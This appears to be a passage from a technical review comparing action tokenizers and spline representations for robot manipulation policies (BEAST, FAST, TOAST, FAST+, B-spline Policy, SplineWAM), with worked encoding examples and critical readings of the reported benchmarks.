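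A real recording would not fit this neatly. If the joint trembled, reversing direction at every step, most of the tremor would disappear, because ten smooth bumps cannot reproduce it. That smoothing may be welcome, but it is less so when a gripper snaps shut between one step and the next, because a cubic spline turns the sudden change into a ramp with ripples on either side.

### Degree and rounding range in the released code

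Zhou and colleagues do not state the degree their trained policies used or the range of control-point values they mapped to the tokens 0 to 255. The model card for the implementation they released on Hugging Face in January 2026 gives a default degree of 4, with 10 control points for a chunk of 50 steps. But the sample code on the card and on the project page uses degree 3 with 20 control points.

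Degree matters most when there are few control points. A clamped spline of degree 4 with five control points has ten knots, five at each end and none in between. It is a single polynomial over the whole chunk, and every control point affects all of it. If Zhou and colleagues used the default degree of 4 throughout, the policies they trained with five control points, including those for their four real tabletop tasks, represented each chunk this way.

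The code sets the rounding range with a lower and an upper bound on the control points, which by default it updates from each batch it encodes. *BEST*, an unofficial extension of BEAST by Luka-He, describes such bounds as the minimum and maximum of the values in the data. A sharp peak often requires control points outside the normalized range of the actions, and bounds of this kind avoid cutting them off. However, wider bounds make the rounding coarser. With bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, the largest possible rounding error rises from 0.0039 to 0.0059.

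Updating the bounds during training would be risky. If they widened from ±1 to ±1.5 halfway through, token 191, which the policy had learned to associate with 0.498, would then decode to 0.747. The safe procedure is presumably to set the bounds in one pass through the whole dataset, then turn off updating before training.

Two further options are off by default. One fixes the starting position so that chunks join, and requires the user to supply that position when decoding. The other represents the gripper with a spline of degree 0, which can change abruptly. With 10 control points for 20 steps, each value holds for about two steps. If the gripper closes between those two steps, least squares gives both the average of open and closed, so the timing of the change is still approximate.

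### What a fixed formula offers

A learned tokenizer needs a trained encoder and decoder network before a policy can be trained on its tokens. BEAST needs only the percentiles and the rounding bounds, which come from a pass over the data. Changing the number of control points takes minutes, so it is practical to choose a different number for each robot.

BEAST always produces N tokens per action dimension, whatever the movement, which suits parallel decoding. It also means that any token string of the right length decodes to some trajectory. FAST's output varies in length, and decoding fails if the recovered array has the wrong size. In the tests in *ActionCodec2* (2026), a policy held still for the whole chunk when this happened. BEAST cannot fail in this way, although the decoded trajectory can still be a bad one.

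Zhou and colleagues present BEAST as a generalization of ordinary action chunking, which corresponds to a B-spline of degree 0. Unlike a piecewise-constant chunk, a smooth spline has meaningful values between steps. The released decoder accepts arbitrary time points, so a controller could take a chunk recorded at 20 Hz and read it at 100 Hz. This works directly for absolute actions. Step-wise deltas would also need rescaling, because executing five times as many at the same size would move the arm five times too far.

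### Three policies built on BEAST

BEAST-F, the VLA version, builds on Florence-2, a vision-language model with 0.77 billion parameters that condenses each image into 50 tokens. Florence-2's pretraining included drawing boxes around objects and tracing their outlines, which Zhou and colleagues consider a good match for manipulation. They trained BEAST-F to fill all placeholders in one pass, without first pretraining it on a large robot dataset.

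Training ran on four A100 graphics cards at about 6,000 steps an hour, so the longest run on a simulated benchmark, 70,000 steps for LIBERO-Long, would have taken roughly 12 hours. Unlike the paper, the code repository describes BEAST-F as a flow-based model of continuous control points. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published results with discrete tokens should check which version the code trains.

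BEAST-D is a small six-layer transformer trained from scratch, with separate pretrained encoders for images and instructions, and it also predicts discrete tokens in parallel. On seven real tasks with a Franka arm, it averaged a 77% success rate, compared with 53% for BEAST-F. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the small dataset of 50 demonstrations per task. If they are right, the advantage of a pretrained language model, at least in this form, depends on having more robot data.

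BEAST-ACT leaves out the rounding. It modifies ACT, an earlier policy that predicts a chunk of 100 continuous actions, to predict 15 sets of control points instead. On two simulated two-armed tasks, with 500 trials per policy, the workshop version of the paper reports that BEAST-ACT succeeded 83.2% and 22.6% of the time, and ACT 83.0% and 20.6%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the shorter output had no clear effect on success. On a real two-armed robot passing a cube from one hand to the other, BEAST-ACT scored 70% and ACT 49%. With 30 trials each and partial credit for intermediate steps, this is at most weak evidence of an improvement.

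The reduction in tokens varied widely between these experiments. Zhou and colleagues claim four to eight times fewer tokens than binning, which matches their experiments on real Franka robots, where they used 5 control points for 20 steps in one setup and 10 or 15 for 80 steps in the other. In simulation, BEAST-F used 10 control points for 20 steps, which only halved the count, from 140 tokens to 70 for a seven-dimensional arm.

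### Speed

Zhou and colleagues measured inference speed on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Throughput is the number of actions generated per second, and latency is the time to generate one chunk. The last column is their product, which should equal the number of actions per chunk.

| Policy | Parameters | Throughput | Latency | Stated chunk | Throughput × latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.26 billion | 131 Hz | 341 ms | 48 | 45 |
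| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 6 Hz | 164 ms | 1 | 1 |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 288 Hz | 104 ms | 50 | 30 |
| BEAST-F | 0.77 billion | 617 Hz | 19 ms | 50 | 12 |

The throughput and latency figures for BEAST-F are inconsistent. A chunk of 50 actions every 19 milliseconds would be about 2,600 actions per second, not 617. The throughput may include other delays, or the chunk may have been shorter than stated. BEAST-F is faster than π0 on both measures, by a factor of 2.1 in throughput and 5.5 in latency.

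Zhou and colleagues' table compares the speed of whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the tokenizer. It has no entry for Florence-2 with another tokenizer or for BEAST with autoregressive decoding. They credit parallel decoding, which does avoid 70 successive passes for a seven-dimensional chunk with 10 control points, but π0 also has more than four times as many parameters and refines each chunk over several steps. Parallel decoding would also work with binned actions, since their number is fixed too. Fewer tokens should still reduce the computation in each pass, though probably not by much at these lengths.

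### What the ablations on CALVIN show

To find out which design choices matter, Zhou and colleagues trained variants of BEAST-F on CALVIN ABC, which uses three simulated scenes for training and a fourth for testing. The variants with different numbers of control points all used chunks of 20 steps.

| Control points | Tokens for seven dimensions | Average instructions completed in a row (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
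| 5 | 35 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 70 | 4.43 |
| 15 | 105 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 140 | 4.32 |
| 25 | 175 | 4.23 |

Five control points are too few, but the other settings show no clear trend, so the table gives weaker support for choosing ten than for avoiding five. If each policy was tested on the usual 1,000 chains of instructions, the sampling error of a single score is only about 0.04, which would not explain a gap of 0.2. Variation between training runs with different random seeds might explain it, but the ablation reports no repeated runs.

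A shorter token sequence cannot account for most of the B-spline policy's advantage over per-step binning. With 20 control points for 20 steps, the spline gives no compression, yet the policy completed 4.32 instructions. With 25, the spline has more unknowns than data points, and only the ridge penalty makes the solution unique, but the policy still completed 4.23. A Florence-2 policy with per-step binning and autoregressive decoding completed only 1.41.

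Part of BEAST's advantage over binning comes from parallel decoding. In a separate comparison on the same benchmark, BEAST with 10 control points completed about 71% of instructions with autoregressive decoding and 88% with parallel decoding. On LIBERO-Long the difference was small, 84% against 86%. The rest of the advantage could come from the smooth basis or from predicting chunks of actions, because the binned policy discretized single-step actions. The ablation does not include a binned policy that predicts chunks with parallel decoding, which would have separated these explanations.

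Parallel decoding's strong performance is somewhat surprising, given that it chooses each token without conditioning on the others. It may have done well because CALVIN contains few situations in which several different movements are equally likely.

In this setup, the model's score fell to 3.93 when it output the control points as continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens and trained with an absolute-error loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the ability of discrete tokens to represent several possible movements. But the comparison also changes the loss, and that change alone could explain the drop.

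Their preliminary test with flow matching, which can represent alternatives in continuous values, shows that the spline can be useful without rounding. Predicting control points gave the same success rate as predicting raw actions on LIBERO-Long (91.5%) and a slightly higher one on CALVIN ABC (63.6% against 61.6%), with half as many tokens.

Model size made a difference of similar magnitude. A version built on the smaller Florence-2, with 0.23 billion parameters, scored 3.98.

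### Choosing the number of control points

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with half as many control points (N) as there are steps in the chunk, then encoding and decoding at least 100 trajectories and measuring the mean squared error. If the error is below 0.01 on the normalized scale, the spline usually represents the movements well. Repeating the test with other values of N identifies the smallest one that meets the threshold.

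A mean squared error of 0.01 is a loose standard. It corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 on a range of length 2, or 5%. For a hand position that varies over 60 centimetres, that is 3 centimetres, enough to miss a handle. Averaging also hides errors in short events, since a spline can follow a long reach closely and still blur the moment of grasping. The threshold is best used to rule out bad settings.

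Zhou and colleagues note that the number of control points can markedly affect BEAST's success, and they list this sensitivity as a limitation. The best number depends on how smooth the movements are and how often the robot receives commands. In their experience, 5 to 10 control points suit one second of motion. The choice still matters within that range, since its two ends scored 3.88 and 4.43 on CALVIN ABC.

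A setting that works on one benchmark may not work on another. In an independent comparison, *SplineWAM* (2026) found that BEAST was 0.3 points better than plain action chunking on LIBERO-Plus, an extension of LIBERO, but 4.1 points worse on RoboCasa.

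## Frequency coefficients as tokens

BEAST uses the same number of tokens for every chunk, even when the arm is holding still. FAST, the frequency-based tokenizer of Pertsch and colleagues, uses fewer tokens for simple movements than for complicated ones. It represents each chunk as a sum of cosines, rounds most of the coefficients to zero and merges the zeros into fewer tokens.

The main argument for FAST is that it scales well. When trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, the version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens matched the diffusion version with a fifth of the GPU hours, even at folding laundry from a basket. Another FAST policy, trained only on DROID, carried out simple instructions in unfamiliar surroundings on three university campuses. In tests with DROID, it also followed instructions more closely than the diffusion π0, which often ignored them. Both FAST policies used ordinary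 next-token prediction, with no change to the language model's architecture.

### The cosine transform, worked by hand

FAST starts with the same percentile normalization as BEAST, then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each action dimension separately. For a chunk of H steps with values a₀ to a_(H−1), coefficient k is

Cₖ = sₖ Σₜ aₜ cos(πk(2t + 1)/2H),  t = 0, …, H − 1

where s₀ = √(1/H) and every other sₖ = √(2/H). C₀ is the average of the chunk times √H. C₁ measures how closely the chunk resembles half a cosine wave, which is a single sweep from one side to the other, and Cₖ does the same for k half-waves.

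In the notation y = Φw, the columns of Φ are now orthonormal cosines. Each weight is the dot product of the chunk with one column, so encoding needs no regression. Φ has as many columns as the chunk has time steps, so it can represent any chunk exactly, and all the error comes from rounding the weights.

The joint turn that BEAST encoded earlier, sampled at eight steps and rounded to two decimals, is −0.46, −0.34, −0.18, 0, 0.18, 0.34, 0.46, 0.50. These values add up to 0.50, so C₀ = 0.50 × √(1/8) = 0.177. For C₁, the cosines at the eight steps are 0.981, 0.831, 0.556, 0.195 and then the same four numbers in reverse order with a minus sign. Multiplying each value by its cosine, adding the products and halving the sum gives C₁ = −0.965. FAST multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds to the nearest integer.

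| k | Cₖ | 10 × Cₖ | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.177 | 1.77 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.965 | −9.65 | −10 |
| 2 | −0.072 | −0.72 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.016 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.021 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.008 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 |

Three integers now describe the eight steps. To decode them, FAST divides by 10 and adds up the cosines, which gives −0.47, −0.36, −0.19, 0.02, 0.21, 0.37, 0.47 and 0.51. The largest error is 0.034, at the fifth step. The multiplier sets the trade-off between accuracy and compression. With a multiplier of 10, any coefficient smaller than 0.05 in magnitude rounds to zero. A multiplier of 100 would leave six non-zero integers here.

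A gripper command that jumps from −1 to 1 halfway through the chunk has coefficients of −26, 9, −6 and 5 at the odd frequencies and zero at the even ones. Because the high-frequency coefficients do not fall to zero, the jump takes more numbers to encode than the smooth turn, but it stays sharp, whereas a cubic spline with few control points would smooth it out.

### From coefficients to tokens

Suppose a second joint holds still at 0.3 during the same eight steps. Its only non-zero integer is 8, at k = 0. FAST flattens the two sets of integers into one list, with the lowest frequency of every dimension first, then the next frequency of every dimension, and so on:

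2, 8, −10, 0, −1, followed by eleven zeros

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) shortens this list without losing information. Training starts with one symbol for each integer in the dataset. The algorithm merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols into a new symbol and repeats until the vocabulary has 1,024 entries. Long runs of zeros soon become single symbols. To encode a new chunk, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

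This vocabulary is the only part of FAST that must be learned from data, and learning it usually takes a few minutes. Pertsch and colleagues chose BPE because efficient implementations already exist and because its fixed-size vocabulary fits easily into a language model's vocabulary. They expect that other lossless methods, such as Huffman coding, could replace it, but did not test any.

### Why compression should help

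Pertsch and colleagues argue that any sufficiently good compression of the actions will speed up training, because it removes the repetition that lets a model succeed by copying the previous token. On this view, the cosine basis is a choice of convenience, since it is a fixed formula, runs quickly, and leaves only two settings to choose, the multiplier and the vocabulary size. They found that neither needed careful tuning and used the same values for all their single-dataset tokenizers.

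Pertsch and colleagues also tested FAST without BPE, with policies predicting the rounded coefficients one by one. On table clearing and shirt folding, these policies did worse than those using full FAST but better than those using binning. Without BPE, the DCT produces as many tokens as binning, so a shorter sequence cannot explain the advantage over binning. Concentrating the information in a few coefficients evidently helps by itself. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to full FAST to the many repeated zeros, which dilute the training signal and require the model to generate hundreds of tokens.

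They also found that placing low frequencies first made the robot's behaviour more stable, because the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) agree, and in *OAT* they build a learned tokenizer on the same coarse-to-fine principle.

Later evidence on the order is mixed. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite order, which lists all frequencies of one dimension before any of the next. With the full LIBERO training data, the two orders scored about the same, at 91.4% and 91.3%. With a sixteenth of the data, listing one dimension at a time scored higher, at 42.8% against 36.0%. These policies grouped the coefficients with a method other than BPE, so the result may not apply to FAST itself, but it suggests that putting low frequencies first is not essential.

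### What a single token stands for

A BEAST token always refers to one control point of one dimension. FAST tokens have no such fixed correspondence, because BPE merges sequences of coefficients into single tokens. If the vocabulary has an entry for "−10, 0", that token sets the second-lowest frequency of both joints in the example. An entry for "−1, 0, 0, 0" would cover two joints and two frequencies. Each coefficient affects the whole action chunk.

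Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* that the released code merges bytes instead of whole coefficients. The code stores each integer coefficient as a text character, and some characters take more than one byte, so a token can end partway through a coefficient.

Because tokens cover different numbers of coefficients, which coefficients a token represents also depends on the tokens before it. If the policy picks a token for two zeros instead of the correct token for one zero, every later coefficient shifts by one place. In the example, values meant for one joint would go to the other, unless later tokens happened to compensate.

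If the total is wrong, such as 15 or 17 coefficients instead of the 16 in the example, decoding fails, and the robot's next action depends on the software. According to Lee and colleagues, the FAST version of π0 by default falls back on actions computed from dataset statistics. Shirai and colleagues discard the chunk and run the model again on the next observation, which they rarely had to do.

FAST also uses its vocabulary unevenly. FASTer (Liu et al.) reports that, on the Bridge dataset, FAST used only 48% of a 2,048-entry vocabulary, and a single token made up 10% of all tokens. It also reports that policies were harder to train on variable-length token sequences than on fixed-length ones.

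### TOAST: one movement, many token strings

Once a vocabulary contains merged symbols, many different token sequences can encode the same list of integers. With tokens for runs of one, two, four and eight zeros, the eleven zeros in the example can be written in 306 ways. All of them decode to the same movement, but BPE always produces one particular sequence, and the training loss penalizes the policy for choosing any other.

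TOAST, the tokenizer of Shirai and colleagues, varies the spelling during training. It keeps the DCT and the multiplier of 10 but replaces BPE with a unigram model, which gives each of 512 tokens a probability and scores a spelling by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For each training example, TOAST finds the 64 best-scoring spellings and draws one of them with probability

P(tⁱ | q) ≈ P(tⁱ)^α / Σⱼ P(tʲ)^α

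where q is the list of integers and tⁱ is one of the spellings. A small α evens out the odds. If one spelling scores 100 times higher than another, it is ten times as likely to be drawn at α = 0.5, and only 1.6 times as likely at α = 0.1, the value used on LIBERO. The sampling adds almost nothing to training time. When the robot runs, there is no sampling of spellings and the policy simply generates one token string.

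Shirai and colleagues trained policies on smaller and smaller fractions of the LIBERO demonstrations, with three random seeds and 2,000 trials per seed. The deterministic version of TOAST always uses the most probable spelling. "FAST, rebuilt" is FAST with a vocabulary the same size as TOAST's and learned from the same data. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Tokenizer | All data | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
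|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOAST | 91.4 | 84.9 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 |
| TOAST, deterministic | 90.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 36.0 |
| FAST, rebuilt | 92.4 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 34.4 |
| FAST+ | 85.7 | 59.4 | 40.6 | 30.1 | 17.8 |

Varying the token string for each demonstration makes no clear difference when policies train on all the data, but it helps more as demonstrations become scarce. Every policy trained for 30,000 steps, so one with a sixteenth of the data saw each demonstration 16 times as often and had far more opportunity to memorize its exact token string.

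A further test supports this explanation. Shirai and colleagues measured how much worse the policies predicted alternative token sequences for a movement than the standard one. The gap was large after deterministic training and close to zero after training with TOAST.

On four tasks with a real Franka arm and 60 to 200 demonstrations each, TOAST succeeded in 50.8% of trials, the deterministic version in 35.0% and FAST+ in 30.8%. The gain was small in grocery bagging and larger in the other three tasks. The deterministic policies often failed at precise actions such as grasping the rim of a plate.

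TOAST's results suggest that part of FAST's weakness with little data comes from always splitting the same coefficients into the same tokens, which is easy to fix. It is unclear whether the fix needs a unigram model. BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges, would vary the split while keeping BPE, but TOAST did not test it.

### FAST+, a ready-made vocabulary

FAST+ is a version of FAST with a vocabulary that Pertsch and colleagues trained on about one million one-second action chunks, so users don't need to train their own. The data came from single-arm, two-armed and mobile robots. Many recordings were included in several forms, as joint angles and as hand positions relative to the room or the camera. FAST+ used at most half as many tokens as binning on datasets it was not trained on, including those from dexterous hands, humanoids and a self-driving car. In Pertsch and colleagues'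 policy tests, it performed about as well as a vocabulary trained on the task's own dataset.

Shirai and colleagues report much less favourable results for FAST+. It scores 6.7 points below the rebuilt FAST with all the LIBERO data and 16.6 points below with a sixteenth of it. One possible reason is a mismatch in control frequency. About 80% of the FAST+ training mixture runs at 20 or 50 Hz, while LIBERO runs at 10 Hz, so LIBERO chunks have fewer coefficients than most of the chunks from which the merges were learned. FAST+ also has a larger vocabulary, with 2,048 entries against 512, which may need more data. Training a new vocabulary takes only minutes, so it is worth trying for a small dataset.

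### The time it takes to decode

Slow decoding was FAST's main weakness at its release in January 2025. Each token required a pass through a two-billion-parameter language model, while the diffusion version of π0 needed only ten passes per chunk through a 300-million-parameter module. Pertsch and colleagues did not see slow decoding reduce success on their static tasks, although the tests took much longer to run.

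Later measurements vary widely.

| Measured by | Graphics card | Chunk | FAST-type policy | Continuous π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pertsch and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 1 second | about 750 ms | about 100 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, single arm | RTX 5090 | 20 steps, 7 dimensions | 197–556 ms | 176 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, whole body | RTX 5090 | 32 steps, 21 dimensions | 1,100–3,000 ms | about 230 ms |
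| Lee and colleagues, LIBERO | RTX 4090 | 0.4 seconds | at most about 183 ms | about 70 ms |
| Lee and colleagues, DROID | RTX 4090 | 0.4 seconds | at most about 302 ms | about 70 ms |
| Shirai and colleagues (TOAST) | RTX 4090 | 1 second, 8 dimensions | 168 ms | not measured |

The rows differ in software, chunk length and number of tokens, so they do not form a trend. The two figures from Lee and colleagues, for 11 and 20 tokens, differ by roughly 13 milliseconds per extra token. At that rate a 30-token chunk would take about 430 milliseconds, well below the original 750 milliseconds. The FASTer measurements range widely because the number of tokens varies, and a complicated movement can take almost three times as long to generate as a simple one.

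Lee and colleagues limit decoding time so that their policy can generate the next 0.4 seconds of movement while the robot executes the current 0.4 seconds, and the arm never has to wait. This works only if decoding always produces a valid chunk in time. A LIBERO chunk of four steps and seven dimensions needs exactly 28 coefficients, and the time limit allows 11 tokens. Before deployment, their program computes which numbers of remaining coefficients can be filled exactly with each number of remaining tokens. During decoding, it blocks any token that would make a valid chunk impossible, which prevents both decoding failures and late chunks.

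Under simulated delays on LIBERO, the resulting policy succeeded in about 96% of trials, compared with 94 to 95% for the continuous π0. Lee and colleagues tuned their sampling settings on the same benchmark, so the difference may not be meaningful, but the slower decoder did not reduce the success rate. On hardware with low memory bandwidth, such as the Jetson Orin, shortening chunks alone did not make decoding fast enough.

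## Splines whose knots and duration follow the motion

FAST and BEAST chunks each cover a fixed length of time, though the number of tokens in a FAST chunk varies. Another approach is to fix the number of spline parameters and vary the time they cover, so that one prediction can describe a long, easy motion or a short, intricate one. *B-spline Policy* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, July 2026) proposed this as a way to make robots work faster, and *SplineWAM* (Guo, Han and colleagues) applied it to a larger model two months later. Han worked on both papers, so their results are not independent.

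Both policies output continuous numbers. BEST, the extension of BEAST by Luka-He, rounds similar parameters to tokens.

### The case against even spacing

Most manipulation alternates between moving through free space and touching objects. A reach is smooth, and a small deviation halfway through does no harm. Closing the gripper on a 3-centimetre cube takes less time but requires much more precision.

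With ten cubic control points over 20 steps, BEAST has seven knot spans of just under three steps each. If the chunk consists of a 15-step reach and a five-step grasp, about five spans cover the reach, which might need only one or two, and fewer than two cover the grasp. Adding control points refines both parts equally, so most of the extra tokens go to the reach, which was already accurate enough.

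Guo and colleagues also object to executing the same number of steps from every chunk before replanning. The robot then runs the network more often than it needs to in free space, and may act on old images for too long when it touches something. Their model takes a lot of compute to run, so they want long intervals between predictions where the motion is predictable and short ones where it is not.

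### Fitting a demonstration step by step

Adaptive fitting runs once, before training, on a whole demonstration instead of a single chunk:

1. Place knots only at the start and end of the demonstration.
2. Find the control points by least squares.
3. Find the largest error at any recorded step.
4. If that error is within the fitting tolerance ε, stop. Otherwise insert a knot where the error is largest and return to step 2.

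Han and colleagues also cap the number of knots. Their rule for placing each new one comes from FITPACK, an established spline-fitting library.

Suppose a joint stays at 0 until step 5 and then moves 0.1 per step, reaching 0.5 at step 10, and the spline consists of straight pieces. With knots only at the ends, the best single line has its largest error, 0.136, at step 5, where the joint starts to move. Adding a knot there splits the line in two and makes the next fit exact. If the joint had moved at constant speed throughout, the first fit would have been exact and the procedure would have stopped without adding a knot.

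The tolerance limits the largest error, so it is a stricter test than the mean squared error that Zhou and colleagues recommend checking for BEAST. On a scale from −1 to 1, Guo and colleagues allow no error above 0.01 in any dimension at any step on LIBERO, and none above 0.08 on RoboCasa.

A tolerance has to suit the units of the actions. Han and colleagues used 0.002 for most tasks. aryankakad's *cupstack_bspline_act* is an independent reimplementation for a small arm that records joint angles in degrees. There, the same tolerance gave 1.06 recorded steps per knot, so the spline provided almost no compression. A tolerance of 0.2 degrees gave 2.7 steps per knot, and 0.5 degrees gave 4.1.

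### A fixed output that covers a variable time

The number of knots varies between demonstrations, so a network with a fixed output size can predict only a piece of the spline at a time. This is possible because any point on a cubic B-spline depends on only four control points and the knots around them. At each observation, the policy of Han and colleagues predicts the next 16 knots and their control points. The three knots at each end only define the basis functions near the edges, and the middle ten bound the nine spans that make up the usable curve.

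A prediction with nine knot spans covers nine steps if each span is one step long, and 45 if the spans average five steps. In aryankakad's cup-stacking data, windows of 16 knots lasted between 0.53 and 1.47 seconds and averaged 0.84 seconds.

*SplineWAM* uses 36 knots, 30 of which bound the usable curve. The predicted knot times also determine when it replans. The robot executes the steps covered by the first 12 knot–control-point pairs on LIBERO-Plus, or the first 20 on RoboCasa, and then runs the network again. In one real-world trial of plugging in an earphone case, the predicted windows were several times as long as the baseline's 32 steps while the arm carried the plug, and shrank to about 32 steps at the insertion.

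### Playing the curve faster

A continuous curve can run at any speed. If a(t) is the predicted trajectory, a speed-up of n means executing

a_exec(t) = a(nt)

When the spline is sped up by a factor of n, the arm follows the same path in 1/n of the time. Han and colleagues sample the curve 100 times a second at any speed, so a segment meant to last 0.76 seconds still yields 19 commands at four times the speed. Sampling 30 times a second would yield only five or six. Speeding up an ordinary chunk means sending its recorded actions at shorter intervals, with no new points between them.

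Speeding up a motion by a factor of n multiplies velocities by n and accelerations by n², so at n = 4 the arm has to accelerate 16 times as hard. The speedup is the same for a reach as for a grasp, because adaptive knots change how finely the spline describes each phase without changing how fast the robot performs it.

Han and colleagues tested this on three tasks using inexpensive six-joint arms, with 20 trials per setting. They compared spline and chunk versions of two policies, one based on diffusion and the other on ACT-style regression.

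- In Cube Picking, at four times the speed, the spline versions succeeded in 20 and 19 of 20 trials and took 2.45 and 2.08 seconds.
- In Table Cleaning, which involves two cans and two bowls, the spline cut the regression policy's average time at the fourfold setting from 23.57 to 11.80 seconds. It succeeded in 14 trials, against 13 for chunks.
- In Speed Stacking, two arms build a small pyramid of cups and then nest them. The spline raised the regression policy's successes from 8 to 16 at normal speed and from 4 to 13 at double speed. At four times the speed, it failed in all 20 trials.

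The average times include only successful trials, so a policy that fails on difficult layouts can look faster than it is. This matters little for Table Cleaning, where the two versions succeeded about equally often and the average time still halved.

Han and colleagues attribute the stacking failure to the arms' controllers, which could not keep up with the commands. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the diffusion version with splines succeeded 7 times out of 20 at the same nominal speed. The controller limit is still real, and *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models via Time-Discrete and Time-Continuous Velocity Feedforward* (2026) addresses it by giving the controller velocity as well as position from a cubic B-spline. The controller can then command the intended speed directly instead of waiting for a position error to build up.

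DemoSpeedup, an earlier method, speeds up a policy by removing steps from the less delicate parts of the demonstrations before training. In Speed Stacking, it succeeded in 3 trials and took 18.57 seconds, compared with 9.62 seconds for the diffusion policy with splines. However, Han and colleagues gave DemoSpeedup a milder target because it became unreliable otherwise. They configured it to skip every other step in the easy phases and none in the delicate ones.

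The simulation experiments used Push-T, in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline and is scored by how much of the outline the block covers. At four times normal speed, the spline policy scored 0.73 and took 2.87 seconds, while the chunk policy scored 0.59 and took 7.19 seconds. The spline policy took 7.20 seconds at normal speed, so the fourfold speed-up cut its time by a factor of about 2.5. The comparison favours the spline policy somewhat, because it trained on data recorded at 200 Hz and the chunk policy trained on the same data thinned to 10 Hz.

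### SplineWAM in simulation

A world action model predicts future video along with the robot's actions, so during training it also learns what each action does to the scene. Guo and colleagues started from one such model, Fast-WAM, and changed only how it represents actions and which video frames it learns to predict. LIBERO-Plus takes policies trained on ordinary LIBERO and tests them under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions, lighting and instruction wording. Success rates are in percent, and "calls" is the number of times the network runs per episode.

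| Representation | LIBERO-Plus | Calls | RoboCasa | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain action chunks | 66.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 | 21.9 |
| BEAST, ported by Guo and colleagues | 66.6 | 35.5 | 65.0 | 24.6 |
| Adaptive splines | 70.7 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 16.9 |
| Adaptive splines, video frames spread evenly over the window | 73.3 | 27.1 | 71.9 | 17.5 |
| Adaptive splines, video frames at the knots (full method) | 74.5 | 26.2 | 73.5 | 16.3 |

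Adaptive splines account for about half of the full method's gain on LIBERO-Plus and almost none of it on RoboCasa, where they beat plain chunks by 0.4 points. The rest comes from the choice of video frames. A standard world action model takes frames at a fixed interval, so the later part of a long action window may have none. The full method takes frames at the knot times of the fitted demonstration, which puts more of them where the movement is intricate. Spacing the same number of frames evenly over the window brings most of the improvement, so covering the whole window seems to matter more than concentrating frames at the knots.

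Some of the gains on LIBERO-Plus are also larger than a better description of movement would suggest. The full method's biggest lead over plain chunks, 19.4 points, is on reworded instructions. Splines have no obvious connection to language, so the new training targets may have changed what the network learned from its images and text, or the lead may be partly due to luck in a single training run.

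The full method needed 22% fewer network calls than plain chunks on LIBERO-Plus and 26% fewer on RoboCasa, partly because the robot executed more steps per call and partly because episodes ended sooner. On LIBERO-Plus, the robot executed 8.41 steps per call instead of 8, or 5% more. Multiplying steps per call by the number of calls gives about 220 steps per episode for the full method and 269 for plain chunks, so most of the saving came from shorter episodes. On RoboCasa, the robot executed 18.2 steps per call instead of 16, and the two causes contributed about equally.

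Varying how much of each prediction the robot executes gives fairer evidence of efficiency. Guo and colleagues found that the full method could match the best success rate of plain chunks with 2.5 times fewer calls on LIBERO-Plus and 2.2 times fewer on RoboCasa. Executing less of each prediction always helped on LIBERO-Plus, but on RoboCasa success fell when the robot executed either too much or too little.

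### How loose the fit can be

Both groups retrained their policies on demonstrations fitted at several tolerances. The third column gives each tolerance as a share of the full range of action values.

| Benchmark | Tolerance ε | Share of range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.5 | 0.1% | score 0.52 |
| Push-T | 1 | 0.2% | score 0.65 |
| Push-T | 2 | 0.4% | score 0.62 |
| Push-T | 4 | 0.8% | score 0.63 |
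| Push-T | 8 | 1.6% | score 0.65 |
| LIBERO | 0.005 | 0.25% | 98.0% success |
| LIBERO | 0.01 | 0.5% | 96.4% success |
| LIBERO | 0.025 | 1.25% | 90.8% success |
| LIBERO | 0.05 | 2.5% | 74.7% success |

On Push-T, loosening the tolerance from 0.5 to 8 raised the number of recorded actions per knot from 1.12 to 3.34 without lowering the score. On LIBERO, success fell steadily as the fit became looser. The results probably differ partly because Push-T has no gripper and uses absolute positions, while LIBERO requires grasps and uses deltas, which let small errors in the same direction add up over several steps.

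On LIBERO-Plus and RoboCasa, a moderate tolerance did slightly better than the tightest one, and a loose tolerance did worse than plain chunks. Guo and colleagues list using one tolerance per dataset as a limitation, because no single value suits both a repetitive wiping task and a precise insertion.

### Whether adaptive knots explain the gain

Guo and colleagues argue that the spline alone does not explain the improvement, since their port of BEAST also uses one and does no better than plain chunks. They attribute this to the port fixing the duration of each prediction in advance.

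In Guo and colleagues' tolerance sweep, the spline at the tightest tolerance followed the demonstrations almost point by point, yet it already delivered most of the improvement over plain chunks. They conclude that the smooth, continuous parameterization improves accuracy and compression does not. But a spline with nearly one knot per step also has nearly evenly spaced knots and a nearly fixed duration, so adapting them to the motion can't contribute much at that setting either. And if smoothness were enough, the BEAST port should have gained from it too.

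Other differences could reconcile the two findings. The sweep used the full method, including its choice of video frames, which accounted for much of the gain in the main comparison. Adaptive splines are fitted once to the whole demonstration, so neighbouring training targets are pieces of the same curve, whereas BEAST fits each chunk separately. The number of control points may also matter, as it did for BEAST on CALVIN. A comparison with evenly spaced knots, using splines fitted to whole demonstrations at the same average density and trained with the same video frames, would isolate the effect of adaptation.

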